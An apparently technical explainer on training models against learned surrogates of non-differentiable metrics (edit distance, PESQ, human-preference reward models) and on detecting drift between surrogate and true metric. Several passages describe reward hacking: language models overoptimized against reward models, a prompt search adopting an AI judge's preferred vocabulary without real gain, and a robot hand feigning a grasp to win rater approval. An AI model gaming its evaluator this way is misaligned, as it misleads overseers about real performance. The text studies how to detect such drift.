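# Detecting drift between a learned metric surrogate and the true metric during optimization

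## Training a model against a learned copy of a metric

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a numerical score and then adjusts the weights to improve that score. This only works if the score has a derivative. Many of the scores people care about have none, and others come from a laboratory or a panel of human raters and have no formula. A common solution is to train a second network to predict the score, then train the first network to improve the predicted score. The second network is called a *surrogate*, and the score it imitates is the *true metric*.

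A surrogate tends to match the true metric on outputs like those it was trained on, but optimization keeps producing new outputs. *Drift* is growing disagreement between the two on the outputs that optimization currently produces. The surrogate's score alone is not enough to detect drift, because it may keep rising after the true metric has begun to fall. Detection requires other information, and what is available depends on how the surrogate was built and how easily the true metric can be evaluated.

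### Why some metrics give no gradient

Edit distance, the simplest case, counts the character additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Researchers use it to grade scene text recognition, the task of transcribing a word from a photograph. A recognition model outputs a probability for every letter at each position, and the transcription takes the most likely letter at each. Suppose the word is "cat" and the model gives the middle position 0.55 for "o" and 0.45 for "a". The transcription is "cot", at edit distance 1. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46, the model has improved, but the distance is still 1. It drops to 0 only when "a" becomes more likely than "o". The derivative of a step-like metric is zero on the steps and undefined at their edges, as *Learning Surrogate Losses* (Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) describes, so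 it gives no direction for adjusting the model.

The usual substitute for edit distance is cross-entropy, which is differentiable but measures something different, penalizing low probability on the correct letter. In *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions*, Patel (2023) shows two transcriptions with the same edit distance but very different cross-entropies, and notes that cross-entropy keeps penalizing a correct transcription until the model is very confident of it.

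PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, that listeners would give a degraded recording. The program aligns the recording with a clean reference in level and time, passes both through a model of human hearing, adds up the differences and maps the total onto the scale. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) deleted the standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), on 5 January 2024 as out of date, but speech researchers still use it to train and evaluate models.

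Kim, El-Khamy and Lee (2019), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for the Joint Optimization of Perceptual Speech Metric*, rewrote PESQ so that a network could train on it. The original has flat patches because it counts a loudness difference as zero when it is smaller than a quarter of the quieter signal's loudness. It also has jumps because one weighting factor drops to 0 whenever it falls below 3. They kept both and still trained successfully, so some flat patches and jumps are tolerable. They had to remove a recursive filter because gradients could not pass back through its long chain of time steps. They also dropped two alignment routines because their training data was already aligned.

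PESQ as standardized therefore has no usable gradient, though some modified versions do. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to work around this: reinforcement learning, which needs only the metric's values; a hand-modified version of the formula; and a network that approximates the metric. Modifying the formula requires understanding how it works and must be redone for each new metric, while a learned surrogate needs only examples of outputs with their scores.

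### The two-step scheme

Let x be an input, y the right answer, f the trained model (the one whose performance matters) and z = f(x) its output. The true metric is e(z, y), and the surrogate's prediction of it is ê(z, y).

The first step fits the surrogate. Someone collects pairs (z, y), computes e for each, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to shrink the average of (ê(z, y) − e(z, y))². The second step freezes the surrogate and trains f on it, with the update

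θ ← θ − η ∂ê(f(x), y)/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights of f and η for the step size. The minus sign suits edit distance, where lower is better; for PESQ it becomes a plus. By the chain rule the derivative is the product of ∂ê/∂z and ∂z/∂θ, and both exist because both networks are differentiable. The true metric e appears nowhere in this second step. All that f learns there comes from the *slope* of ê at its current outputs, whereas the first step fitted the *value* of ê at outputs collected beforehand.

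Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) used this plain form of the scheme in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*. Their surrogate, Quality-Net, predicted PESQ from the spectrograms of a degraded recording and its clean original. They froze it and used it to fine-tune a speech-denoising model. On test recordings with unfamiliar noises, average PESQ rose from 2.467 to 2.569, and fifteen listeners preferred the new outputs in paired comparisons. The gain came within the first few iterations. After many more iterations, the true score fell while the predicted score kept rising.

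Many later speech systems do not freeze the surrogate. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, describe the common design, in which the surrogate trains alongside f on f's current outputs, each labelled with its real PESQ score. With PESQ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the surrogate minimizes

(ê(y, y) − 1)² + (ê(z, y) − e(z, y))²

so that a clean recording compared with itself scores 1 and everything else scores what PESQ gives it. The same study ran a blind listening test with twelve audio experts, who generally preferred models trained without any PESQ term. PESQ is itself a stand-in for listeners, and no comparison of ê with e can expose a gap between e and what listeners want. That gap is a separate problem from drift.

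### A surrogate for edit distance

Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, built a surrogate for edit distance that shows the choices involved. They did not have a network take in z and y together and output a number, which is how Grabocka and colleagues do it. Their network h turns any string, or any table of letter probabilities, into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the surrogate is the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists:

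ê(z, y) = ‖h(z) − h(y)‖

Even before training, this form guarantees that the prediction, like edit distance, is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero when z and y are identical.

The loss for fitting h has two terms:

(ê(z, y) − e(z, y))² + λ(‖∂ê/∂z‖ − 1)²

The first term is the squared error from the general scheme. The second, with weight λ, pushes the length of the surrogate's gradient towards 1. Without it, a surrogate could match e closely at its training points and still be nearly flat or very steep around them, and either would spoil the training of f. Patel and colleagues borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, where it stabilizes training. The second term controls the size of the surrogate's gradient but not its direction. No term could directly enforce the right direction, since e has no gradient to compare with, so they judged the direction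 by whether f improved at the task.

They then compared three sources of training pairs. In *global* approximation, a random generator creates pairs by taking a word from a text corpus and corrupting it with random edits, with every edit distance in the range equally common. *Local* approximation pairs the current outputs of f with their correct answers. *Local-global* approximation uses both sources. Surrogates trained only on the generator's pairs approximated the metric poorly on f's outputs. Local training gave a good approximation, but f did not improve on edit distance.

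They report this comparison on a related task, drawing rotated boxes around text, where the metric is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The detector began with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 77.37%. Further training against the global surrogate lowered it to 74.81%, while the local surrogate raised it to 77.98% and the combination to 80.66%. The local and combined surrogates had similarly low error on f's outputs, roughly a tenth of the global one's. Comparing ê with e on current outputs can therefore miss this problem, because a surrogate can agree closely with the metric there and still have a slope that hardly helps. Patel and colleagues attribute the local surrogate's small gain to overfitting to f's outputs, which made it generalize badly just beyond them, where the next update takes f.

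Each round of the full procedure trains the surrogate for a number of steps with the model f fixed, then trains f with the surrogate fixed. Patel and colleagues applied it to text recognizers that had already finished training on cross-entropy. Total edit distance fell from 260 to 157 on one benchmark of photographed words and from 1,135 to 1,013 on a harder one. A stronger recognizer improved less, from 868 to 837 on the harder benchmark, and the share of words it got entirely right fell very slightly. Patel's later thesis adds a filter that drops training examples on which the surrogate ê approximates the true metric e badly.

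### Unfamiliar outputs and missing data

The global surrogate's failure is a small example of what can happen when inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training examples. The surrogate was fitted only to strings from the random generator, which puts probability 1 on a single letter at each position. The recognizer produces blends, such as 0.55 "o" and 0.45 "a", so the surrogate's predictions for its output are extrapolations.

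*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data would reduce. Suppose a surrogate for an enzyme's activity is fitted to measurements between 20 and 40 °C. Many curves fit those measurements equally well but disagree about the activity at 70 °C, and a few measurements there would rule most of them out. Instrument noise is not epistemic, because repeated readings at 30 °C would scatter however many the laboratory took. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of design by surrogate, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) say the field's main difficulty is epistemic uncertainty outside the available data, where an optimizer can exploit the surrogate's errors.

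### How much access there is to the true metric

Edit distance takes almost no time to compute, and PESQ is fairly fast too. When e is this quick to compute, the surrogate is needed only to supply a gradient, and whoever runs the training can compute e on every output, or at least on every batch. They can plot e beside ê, measure the error between them, refit the surrogate on fresh labels and stop the run as soon as e worsens. If drift still goes unnoticed, it is mostly because no one made these checks. Given the result for local surrogates above, the curve of e is more important to watch than the error of ê.

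Detecting drift is harder when each value of e requires an experiment, a long simulation or a person's time. Kim, Gu and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a single query may be a clinical trial and researchers have a limited budget. Such a budget still allows *spot-checks*, which evaluate selected current outputs with the true metric. A modest number of spot-checks can also show whether ê and e still rank outputs in the same order. Signals that need no labels, such as disagreement among several surrogates, help researchers choose which outputs to check, and the labels from these checks can be reused to refit the surrogate.

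Sometimes e is out of reach for the whole run. In offline optimization a designer has a fixed set of past designs with their scores and must propose better ones without testing any along the way, because, as Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, note, new evaluations may be expensive, slow or even risky. Often there is no model f here at all. The design z itself takes the place of the weights and climbs the surrogate directly:

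z ← z + η ∂ê(z)/∂z

The designer can still test the surrogate on past designs held back from its training, but good results there are weak reassurance. Qian and colleagues review proofs that average accuracy is not enough. For some families of problems, a surrogate can learn to predict almost all values well, and an efficient algorithm can find good solutions by querying e, but no algorithm can find a reasonable solution from any practical number of random samples, because the optimum lies in the few regions that the samples leave unclear. They also prove that, for several standard algorithms, accuracy along the *trajectory* (the sequence of outputs the optimizer visits) is sufficient. Confirming that accuracy would take values of e along the trajectory, which the designer doesn't have. The remaining options are to check disagreement among surrogates, check distance from the training data,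 or use surrogates built to avoid high scores on unfamiliar designs. These can warn of drift but cannot measure it, so the designer has no direct evidence until someone tests the final candidates.

### When the true metric is human judgement

A *reward model* is a surrogate for human preference, used to train language models. It is needed because people can rate far fewer outputs than a training run generates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine this with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer, so no surrogate is needed.

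Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, asked hired labelers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Every pair in a ranking became a training example. For a prompt x, a preferred response z₁ and a rejected one z₂, the reward model minimizes

−log σ(ê(x, z₁) − ê(x, z₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model's score and does not need its slope. The surrogate is there to replace human labour more than to supply a missing derivative.

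The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. No human rating corresponds to a reward of 2.3, so the squared error (ê − e)² has no meaning here. A check has to test whether the reward model and people rank responses in the same order.

People do not fully agree on which output is better either. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers left out of their training 69.6% of the time. A reward model can therefore be expected to disagree with a given person on about three comparisons in ten, and a spot-check needs enough comparisons to distinguish a real decline from this normal level of disagreement. More labels would not remove the disagreement, because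 most of it reflects differences between people rather than a lack of data. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeatedly collect new comparisons on the latest model and fit a new reward model to them, though most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

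## What drift is and why optimization produces it

Training a denoiser against Quality-Net, the frozen surrogate for PESQ, eventually lowered real PESQ while the predicted score kept rising. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to Quality-Net's training data, which consisted of noisy recordings and the outputs of one existing denoiser. Each update to the new denoiser changed the speech it produced, until that speech no longer resembled anything in the training data.

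They compare the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs made by following a network's gradient until the network gives a wrong answer. An attacker changes an image's pixels in whatever direction raises a classifier's score for the wrong label. Similarly, training changes the denoiser's weights in whatever direction raises Quality-Net's score. Neither procedure distinguishes a rise caused by real improvement from one caused by the network's error.

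As precautions, Fu and colleagues constrained Quality-Net so that a small change in the spectrogram could cause only a small change in the score, and they let the denoiser make frequencies quieter but not add sound. Quality-Net's score and the true metric still diverged. Their explanation, that the denoiser produced outputs unfamiliar to Quality-Net, is plausible, but they ran no separate experiment to test it, and unfamiliar outputs are only one of several reasons why a surrogate and a metric diverge under optimization.

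### Level, order and gradient direction

The surrogate ê can disagree with the true metric e in three ways, which do not matter equally. In *drift in level*, the difference between the two scores, ê(z, y) − e(z, y), grows on current outputs. In *drift in order*, ê and e rank a growing share of pairs of current outputs oppositely. In *drift in gradient direction*, a small step up the surrogate's slope no longer improves the true metric. The practical test for this last form is to compute e before and after such a step.

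If the surrogate has a constant offset, such as ê = e + 0.5, its level is wrong for every output, but it orders every pair correctly and has the same slope as e. Training therefore proceeds just as it would with the true metric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this case to show that an error in the surrogate does not by itself misdirect a search. The effect depends on how the error relates to the outputs that optimization favours.

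Real surrogates can come close to this. In their 2026 study of PESQ losses, de Oliveira and colleagues used real PESQ and a surrogate trained alongside a denoiser to score recordings unlike the training data.

| Recordings | Real PESQ | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unprocessed | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| Denoised, model trained without the surrogate | 2.21 | 1.78 |
| Denoised, model trained with the surrogate | 2.16 | 1.75 |

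The surrogate scored the noisy speech too high and the denoised speech too low, so a true difference of 0.97 appeared as 0.17. It still put the three averages in the right order, including the small loss that came with training against the surrogate. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute that loss to the surrogate's narrow training data. Three averages are a weak test of order, though, because a surrogate can rank systems correctly and still misrank many individual recordings.

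An error in level can be harmful when it varies from output to output. Training usually improves an average over many outputs, and a surrogate that ranks every output correctly can still be wrong about whether the average rose or fell. Suppose ê = e², and an update moves e from 4 to 4.5 on one output and from 2 to 1.4 on another. The true total falls from 6 to 5.9, while the surrogate's total rises from 20 to 22.2.

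Gradient direction can fail while level and order look almost perfect. Let the true metric be e(z) = z, and let the surrogate add a fine ripple:

ê(z) = z + 0.01 sin(1000z)

The error never exceeds 0.01, and the surrogate correctly orders any two outputs more than 0.02 apart. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000z), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at almost half of all points. An optimizer that takes small steps will get stuck at the nearest local optimum. The smoothness constraint on Quality-Net and the gradient penalty that Patel and colleagues used for edit distance both guard against this sort of error, but not against a slope that is smooth and points the wrong way.

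### Why average accuracy does not protect a search

A search depends mostly on the surrogate's scores for its top-ranked outputs, but people usually judge a surrogate by its average error on held-out examples. An average over all candidates carries little information about the *champion*, the candidate with the highest surrogate score.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove this with small constructed examples. Of 100 candidates, one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Surrogate A is wrong by 0.2 on every candidate, so its mean squared error is 0.04. It scores the valuable candidate at 0.8 or more and the others at 0.2 or less, so its highest-scoring candidate is the valuable one. Surrogate B is right on 99 candidates but scores one worthless candidate at 2. Its mean squared error is also 0.04 (2²/100), but its highest-scoring candidate is worthless.

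The same can happen with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared spread of the true values, so that 1 means perfect prediction. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the surrogate is exactly right except on one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. R² is then 1 − 1.21/250, or about 0.995, yet the candidate with the highest score is worthless. Measuring order over the whole set doesn't reveal the problem either, because the surrogate reverses only 500 of the 250,000 pairs with different true values. Conversely, a surrogate that predicts 0 and 10 for two candidates worth 0 and 1 has an R² of −161 but picks the right one.

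Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate is safe on every possible set of candidates only if it never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than the acceptable loss. No average can establish this, because the order must be right for every such pair.

These examples are contrived, and errors in practice may spread more evenly, so Ma and Zhao also fitted 432 surrogates to design problems for which they knew every true value. Under the worst of six conditions, the rank correlation between R² and the value lost by trusting the surrogate's choice was only 0.33. In one comparison, two linear surrogates each overestimated about a quarter of the candidates by more than the tolerance, but only one surrogate ever chose an overestimated candidate, and it did so every time. Checking the candidates that the surrogates chose tracked the losses far better.

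The way selection concentrates errors explains such results. If a surrogate badly overrates a share p of candidates, and those candidates get the highest scores, then the champion of N random candidates is an overrated one whenever the set contains any. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an error affects one candidate in a hundred, a search over a hundred candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one affected candidate. In the worst case, the search selects an affected candidate whenever one is present. A surrogate whose large errors fall on mediocre candidates will do much better, but the average error does not distinguish between these cases.

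### The optimizer's curse

None of this requires the surrogate to be biased. Let e₁ to e_N be the true values of N candidates and let the surrogate's scores be êᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ, where each error εᵢ averages zero. Write c for the champion and E for the average over the errors. Then

E[ê_c] = E[max êᵢ] ≥ max E[êᵢ] = max eᵢ ≥ E[e_c]

The first inequality holds because the largest of several scores is never below the score of any one fixed candidate. The second holds because no candidate has a higher true value than the best one. So although each candidate's score is right on average, the champion's score is on average too high. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It happens because choosing the top score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for good candidates.

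The size of the effect depends on the scale of the errors, σ, and on N. Let M be the largest of the errors, or zero if they are all negative. The champion's overestimate cannot exceed M. For any t > 0, the quantity exp(tM) is at most 1 plus the sum of all the exp(tεᵢ). If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, each exp(tεᵢ) averages at most exp(t²σ²/2), which gives

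exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ (N + 1) exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ ln(N + 1)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln(N + 1))/σ, where the bound becomes

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln(N + 1)) ≤ 2σ√(ln N)

With σ = 0.1 and N = 100, the last and simplest form is about 0.43 and the tighter one about 0.30. Ma and Zhao also prove a lower bound of (1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) for the case in which all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and Gaussian. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For the same σ and N, this lower bound is about 0.15, and the exact average in that case is about 0.25. On a metric that runs from 0 to 1, a surrogate with a typical error of 0.1 can therefore overstate the selected candidate's score by a quarter of the scale.

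The upper bound allows the errors to depend on one another, but it requires them to have zero mean and light tails. The lower bound assumes that the candidates have equal true value. When candidates differ widely in quality, selection depends mostly on true value and the inflation is smaller. Both bounds apply to a single choice from a fixed list, whereas gradient training creates new outputs by following the surrogate's gradient, which includes the effect of its errors. The errors on those outputs are not guaranteed to have zero mean.

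The inflation grows slowly with the size of the search. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the tighter bound only from 0.30 to 0.43.

### From overstatement to decline

The optimizer's curse makes results disappointing, but it does not by itself make them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which true values and errors are independent and Gaussian and the errors average zero. Among outputs with surrogate score ê, the average true value is

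μ + (ê − μ) · Var(e) / (Var(e) + Var(ε))

where μ is the mean true value. If the two variances are equal, every point gained on the surrogate brings half a point on the true metric. The gap between the scores widens without limit, yet the true metric never falls. Drift in level is thus compatible with an optimization run that is still worth continuing, and a fall in the true metric needs some further cause.

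One such cause is that the errors have heavier tails than the true values. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error on an ordinary output than from an outstanding output. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on the correlation between the true goal and the score among outputs scoring above a high cut-off. When the goal has the heavier tail, selecting for the score remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, the correlation shrinks to zero and further optimization achieves nothing. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative and optimization does harm.

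Drift also arises when the surrogate's error depends on where the outputs lie. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that longer is always better, which is accurate for its training examples but false for the very long answers that optimization goes on to produce. The surrogate's slope then consistently points in the wrong direction, so further optimization makes the answers worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the general explanation of the problem in language models: strong optimization moves outputs into regions that were sparse in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

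Drift can also occur without moving far from the training data. Wahi notes that a surrogate may already have a large error close to the starting point, and that optimization can exploit it by making a rare output common. For example, a method called *best-of-n* draws n responses from an unchanged language model and returns the one the surrogate scores highest. This can lower the true metric even though the original model could have written every response it returns.

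### The rise and fall in experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true metric. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 comparisons and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

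They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the model's responses have moved from those of the starting model. With d for its square root, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

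Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Held-out accuracy may therefore help compare surrogates of the same kind, though it guarantees nothing about any one of them. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

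Gao and colleagues connect α with the noise that causes the optimizer's curse and β with reward-model failures on unfamiliar responses. This reading fits their Gaussian calculation, in which noise alone cannot make the gold score fall. Their distance d is not a general measure of overoptimization, because reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n in KL divergence for the same gain or loss. The gold model was also a neural network of the same family as the reward models trained to imitate it, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and people.

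### Other curves

A rise followed by a fall is one of four curves that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes for best-of-n and related methods. The others are steady gain, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. The outcome depends on how the average true value of responses changes from the bottom of the surrogate's ranking to the top. As n grows, best-of-n draws more of its responses from near the top. If the average true value rises all the way up the ranking, more samples always help. If it drops near the top, the average true value of the selected responses rises at first, then falls as more of them come from that region.

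One experiment deliberately produced a fall in the true reward by using a surrogate that equalled it except among the highest-scoring responses, where the relationship was reversed. The true reward rose with n and then fell. In tests with trained reward models, when a surrogate disagreed with the true reward from the start, it was best not to optimize at all.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point. That is too strong. Let r(u) = 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, which rises, dips and rises again. Its average under best-of-n is

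1.08n/(n + 1) − 1.92n/(n + 2) + n/(n + 3)

This gives 0.150 for n = 1, 0.160 for n = 2, 0.151 for n = 10 and 0.158 for n = 100, so the curve changes direction twice. With best-of-n, the curve changes direction no more often than r does. A falling true metric shows that optimization is doing harm at that point in the run, but neither a fall nor a rise guarantees that the trend will continue.

The true metric can also stay flat while the surrogate improves. Wahi reports that an automated search revised the instructions given to a language model that looked for defects. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, and the share of the model's explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

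How much optimization a surrogate can bear depends on its data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the problem as a choice among responses with Gaussian true values, where the only information is a set of M comparisons. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Up to about log M, more optimization brings more gain. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no further information about which responses are better, and additional optimization can only follow the surrogate's errors. They then repeated the gold-model experiment with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each surrogate followed √log M closely, though plain log M fitted almost as well. By the square-root formula,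 the 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The same number of training steps may therefore be safe with one surrogate and harmful with another.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that in their model a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the proxy goal contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. They also prove that with any smaller amount of information, some proxy still improves outcomes if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough. They call this Goldilocks' law.

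### When the true metric is at fault

In all these cases the surrogate departs from e, but a system can also score well on e itself and be worse for the people it serves. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a denoiser solely to maximize a differentiable version of PESQ. On a standard test set, it scored 3.82 on the real PESQ, against 2.78 for the same network trained on squared error and 1.97 for the unprocessed noisy recordings. Ten audio experts rated the outputs blind and placed this model last, below the noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts.

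Another of their models, trained to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible, put a loud click at the start of each recording. They found that the click alone was enough to raise the score. Replacing only the first sample of each noisy file with the value 666 gave an average PESQ of 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard for that test set in June 2024. PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings, and the click distorts that loudness estimate so badly that PESQ then underestimates the noise. The click itself is left out of the comparison because the next step multiplies the first sample by zero.

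That 3.46 is a real PESQ score, so no drift is involved, and finding the fault takes a different metric or a human listener. Combining PESQ with other training goals reduces the fault but doesn't remove it. In the 2026 study, de Oliveira and colleagues compared three versions of a denoiser, trained with no, moderate and strong weight on a differentiable PESQ. Real PESQ rose with the weight, from 2.91 to 3.56 to 3.73 on recordings like the training data, but listeners overall preferred the version with no PESQ weight and ranked the strongly weighted one last.

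The same distinction applies when the true metric is a human rating. Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, which they measured, from the mismatch between the labels and what people want, which they could not observe in their set-up. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved, so a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have encouraged the same behaviour.

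Both problems can occur in a single run. De Oliveira and colleagues took six noisy recordings and adjusted the individual audio samples directly to maximize the differentiable version of PESQ. The differentiable score reached 4.40 on average, but real PESQ reached only 3.76, and for some recordings it eventually fell while the differentiable score was still improving. This divergence is drift, here between a metric and a hand-modified copy of it. The other problem is that real PESQ rose from 1.91 for the noisy originals to 3.76 even though the recordings became worse. They contained distortions and louder noise, and their average score on POLQA, the metric that replaced PESQ as the international standard, dropped from 3.46 to 2.73.

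## Spot-checks against the true metric

Edit distance is fast enough to compute that a training program can check the surrogate against it on every output. *FEDS* (Patel and Matas, 2021) used this check to choose which outputs a text recognizer should learn from. It found that the surrogate was wrong about edit distance on a large fraction of the recognizer's outputs, and argued that following the surrogate's gradient on those outputs only adds noise to training.

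### Checking every output

FEDS (Filtered Edit Distance Surrogate) alternates between training the surrogate and training the recognizer f, as the earlier procedure of Patel and colleagues did, but the surrogate learns only from f's current outputs. While f trains, for each image x with correct transcription y, the program

1. runs f to get a table of letter probabilities, z;
2. computes the surrogate's score ê(z, y) and the real distance e(z, y);
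3. ignores the image if the two differ by more than 0.25;
4. otherwise updates f with the surrogate's gradient.

Edit distances are whole numbers, so an estimate that is off by less than 0.5 still rounds to the correct value. Patel and Matas set their threshold at 0.25, the middle of that range, because a much smaller threshold would discard so many images that training slows down, while a larger one would let in more bad gradients.

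Patel's thesis reports total edit distances over ten test sets of photographed words. For a recognizer that had finished training with cross-entropy on 14.4 million synthetic images, the total was 4,079. It was 3,832 after further training against the unfiltered surrogate and 3,623 after FEDS, which is 11.2% below the starting total. With a stronger recognizer, the total fell from 3,050 to 2,961 without the filter and to 2,809 with it. The filter may not account for all of the improvement, because FEDS also dropped the random generator that had supplied some of the unfiltered surrogate's training pairs, and no reported experiment changed only one of the two.

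There is also some doubt about what the recognizer was trained to do. The printed loss is

min(|ê(z, y) − e(z, y)|, λ), with λ = 0.25

When the error exceeds λ, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, as intended. Below λ, the gradient is that of ê when ê is above the measured distance e, and minus that of ê when ê is below e, so training pulls ê towards e. If e is 1, for example, training lowers an ê of 1.2 but raises an ê of 0.8. The printed loss would therefore keep a wrong transcription wrong, because it pulls the surrogate's score towards zero only when the transcription is already correct.

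The accompanying text instead says that the recognizer learns to minimize the surrogate on the images that pass the filter, which would require a loss equal to ê when |ê − e| ≤ λ and to a constant otherwise. The thesis repeats both the formula and the description, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The results don't resolve it either, because the recognizer transcribed about 86% of the test words correctly before FEDS, and the two losses have the same gradient for a correct transcription. The version in the text is probably the better one to reimplement.

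Both versions filter on the value of ê, not its gradient, so an image can pass even when the gradient points the wrong way. The filter can still detect drift without extra computation, because a growing share of rejected images means that the surrogate's values are drifting. The average of e over recent batches is a better indicator of whether the recognizer is still improving.

### Random outputs or champions

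When measuring each value of e takes a day in a laboratory, someone has to choose what to measure. Ma and Zhao show why this choice matters with a case from materials science. An autonomous laboratory, guided by a model's ranking of millions of candidate crystals, reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other scientists re-examined the evidence for those particular compounds and concluded that most were misidentified or already known. Better figures for the model's average accuracy would not have revealed this.

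A candidate is *overrated* if the surrogate's score exceeds its true value by more than some tolerance. To estimate how common overrated candidates are, one can measure the true values of randomly drawn candidates and count the overrated ones. But people usually want to know how often the search would end up with an overrated candidate. To estimate that, one can imitate the search by drawing a pool of N candidates, measuring only the one the surrogate scores highest, and repeating with fresh pools.

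The number of checks needed follows from a short calculation. If a share ρ of champions were overrated, n independent champion checks would all come out clean with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of ρ at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 1% this gives 299 checks. A good approximation for small ρ is 3/ρ.

Random checks must be far more numerous than checks of champions to give the same assurance. As shown earlier, if a share p of all candidates is overrated, the champion of a pool of 100 could be overrated with probability up to 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Keeping that probability below 1% requires p to be below about 0.01%, and ruling out a higher p takes 29,808 clean random checks. Apart from rounding, this is the number of clean champion checks needed multiplied by the pool size. The table gives the highest rate of overrated champions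 still possible, at 95% confidence, after a given number of clean checks with pools of 100.

| Clean checks | If they were champions | If they were random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 29,808 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the surrogate stays the same, the pools come from the same source as those in the real search, measurements are exact, and the number of checks was fixed in advance. A plan that allows one overrated champion needs 473 checks for the same 1% guarantee.

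The right-hand column describes the worst case. A surrogate may do far better, but it takes many random checks to tell a good case from a bad one. For example, a surrogate might give its top score to a small group, 0.02% of all candidates, whose members are either all excellent or all worthless. A pool of 100 contains a member of the group about 2% of the time, and that member is then the champion. Random checks provide no information about the group until one lands in it, which takes 5,000 checks on average, compared with about 50 when checking champions.

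### Whether the search missed something better

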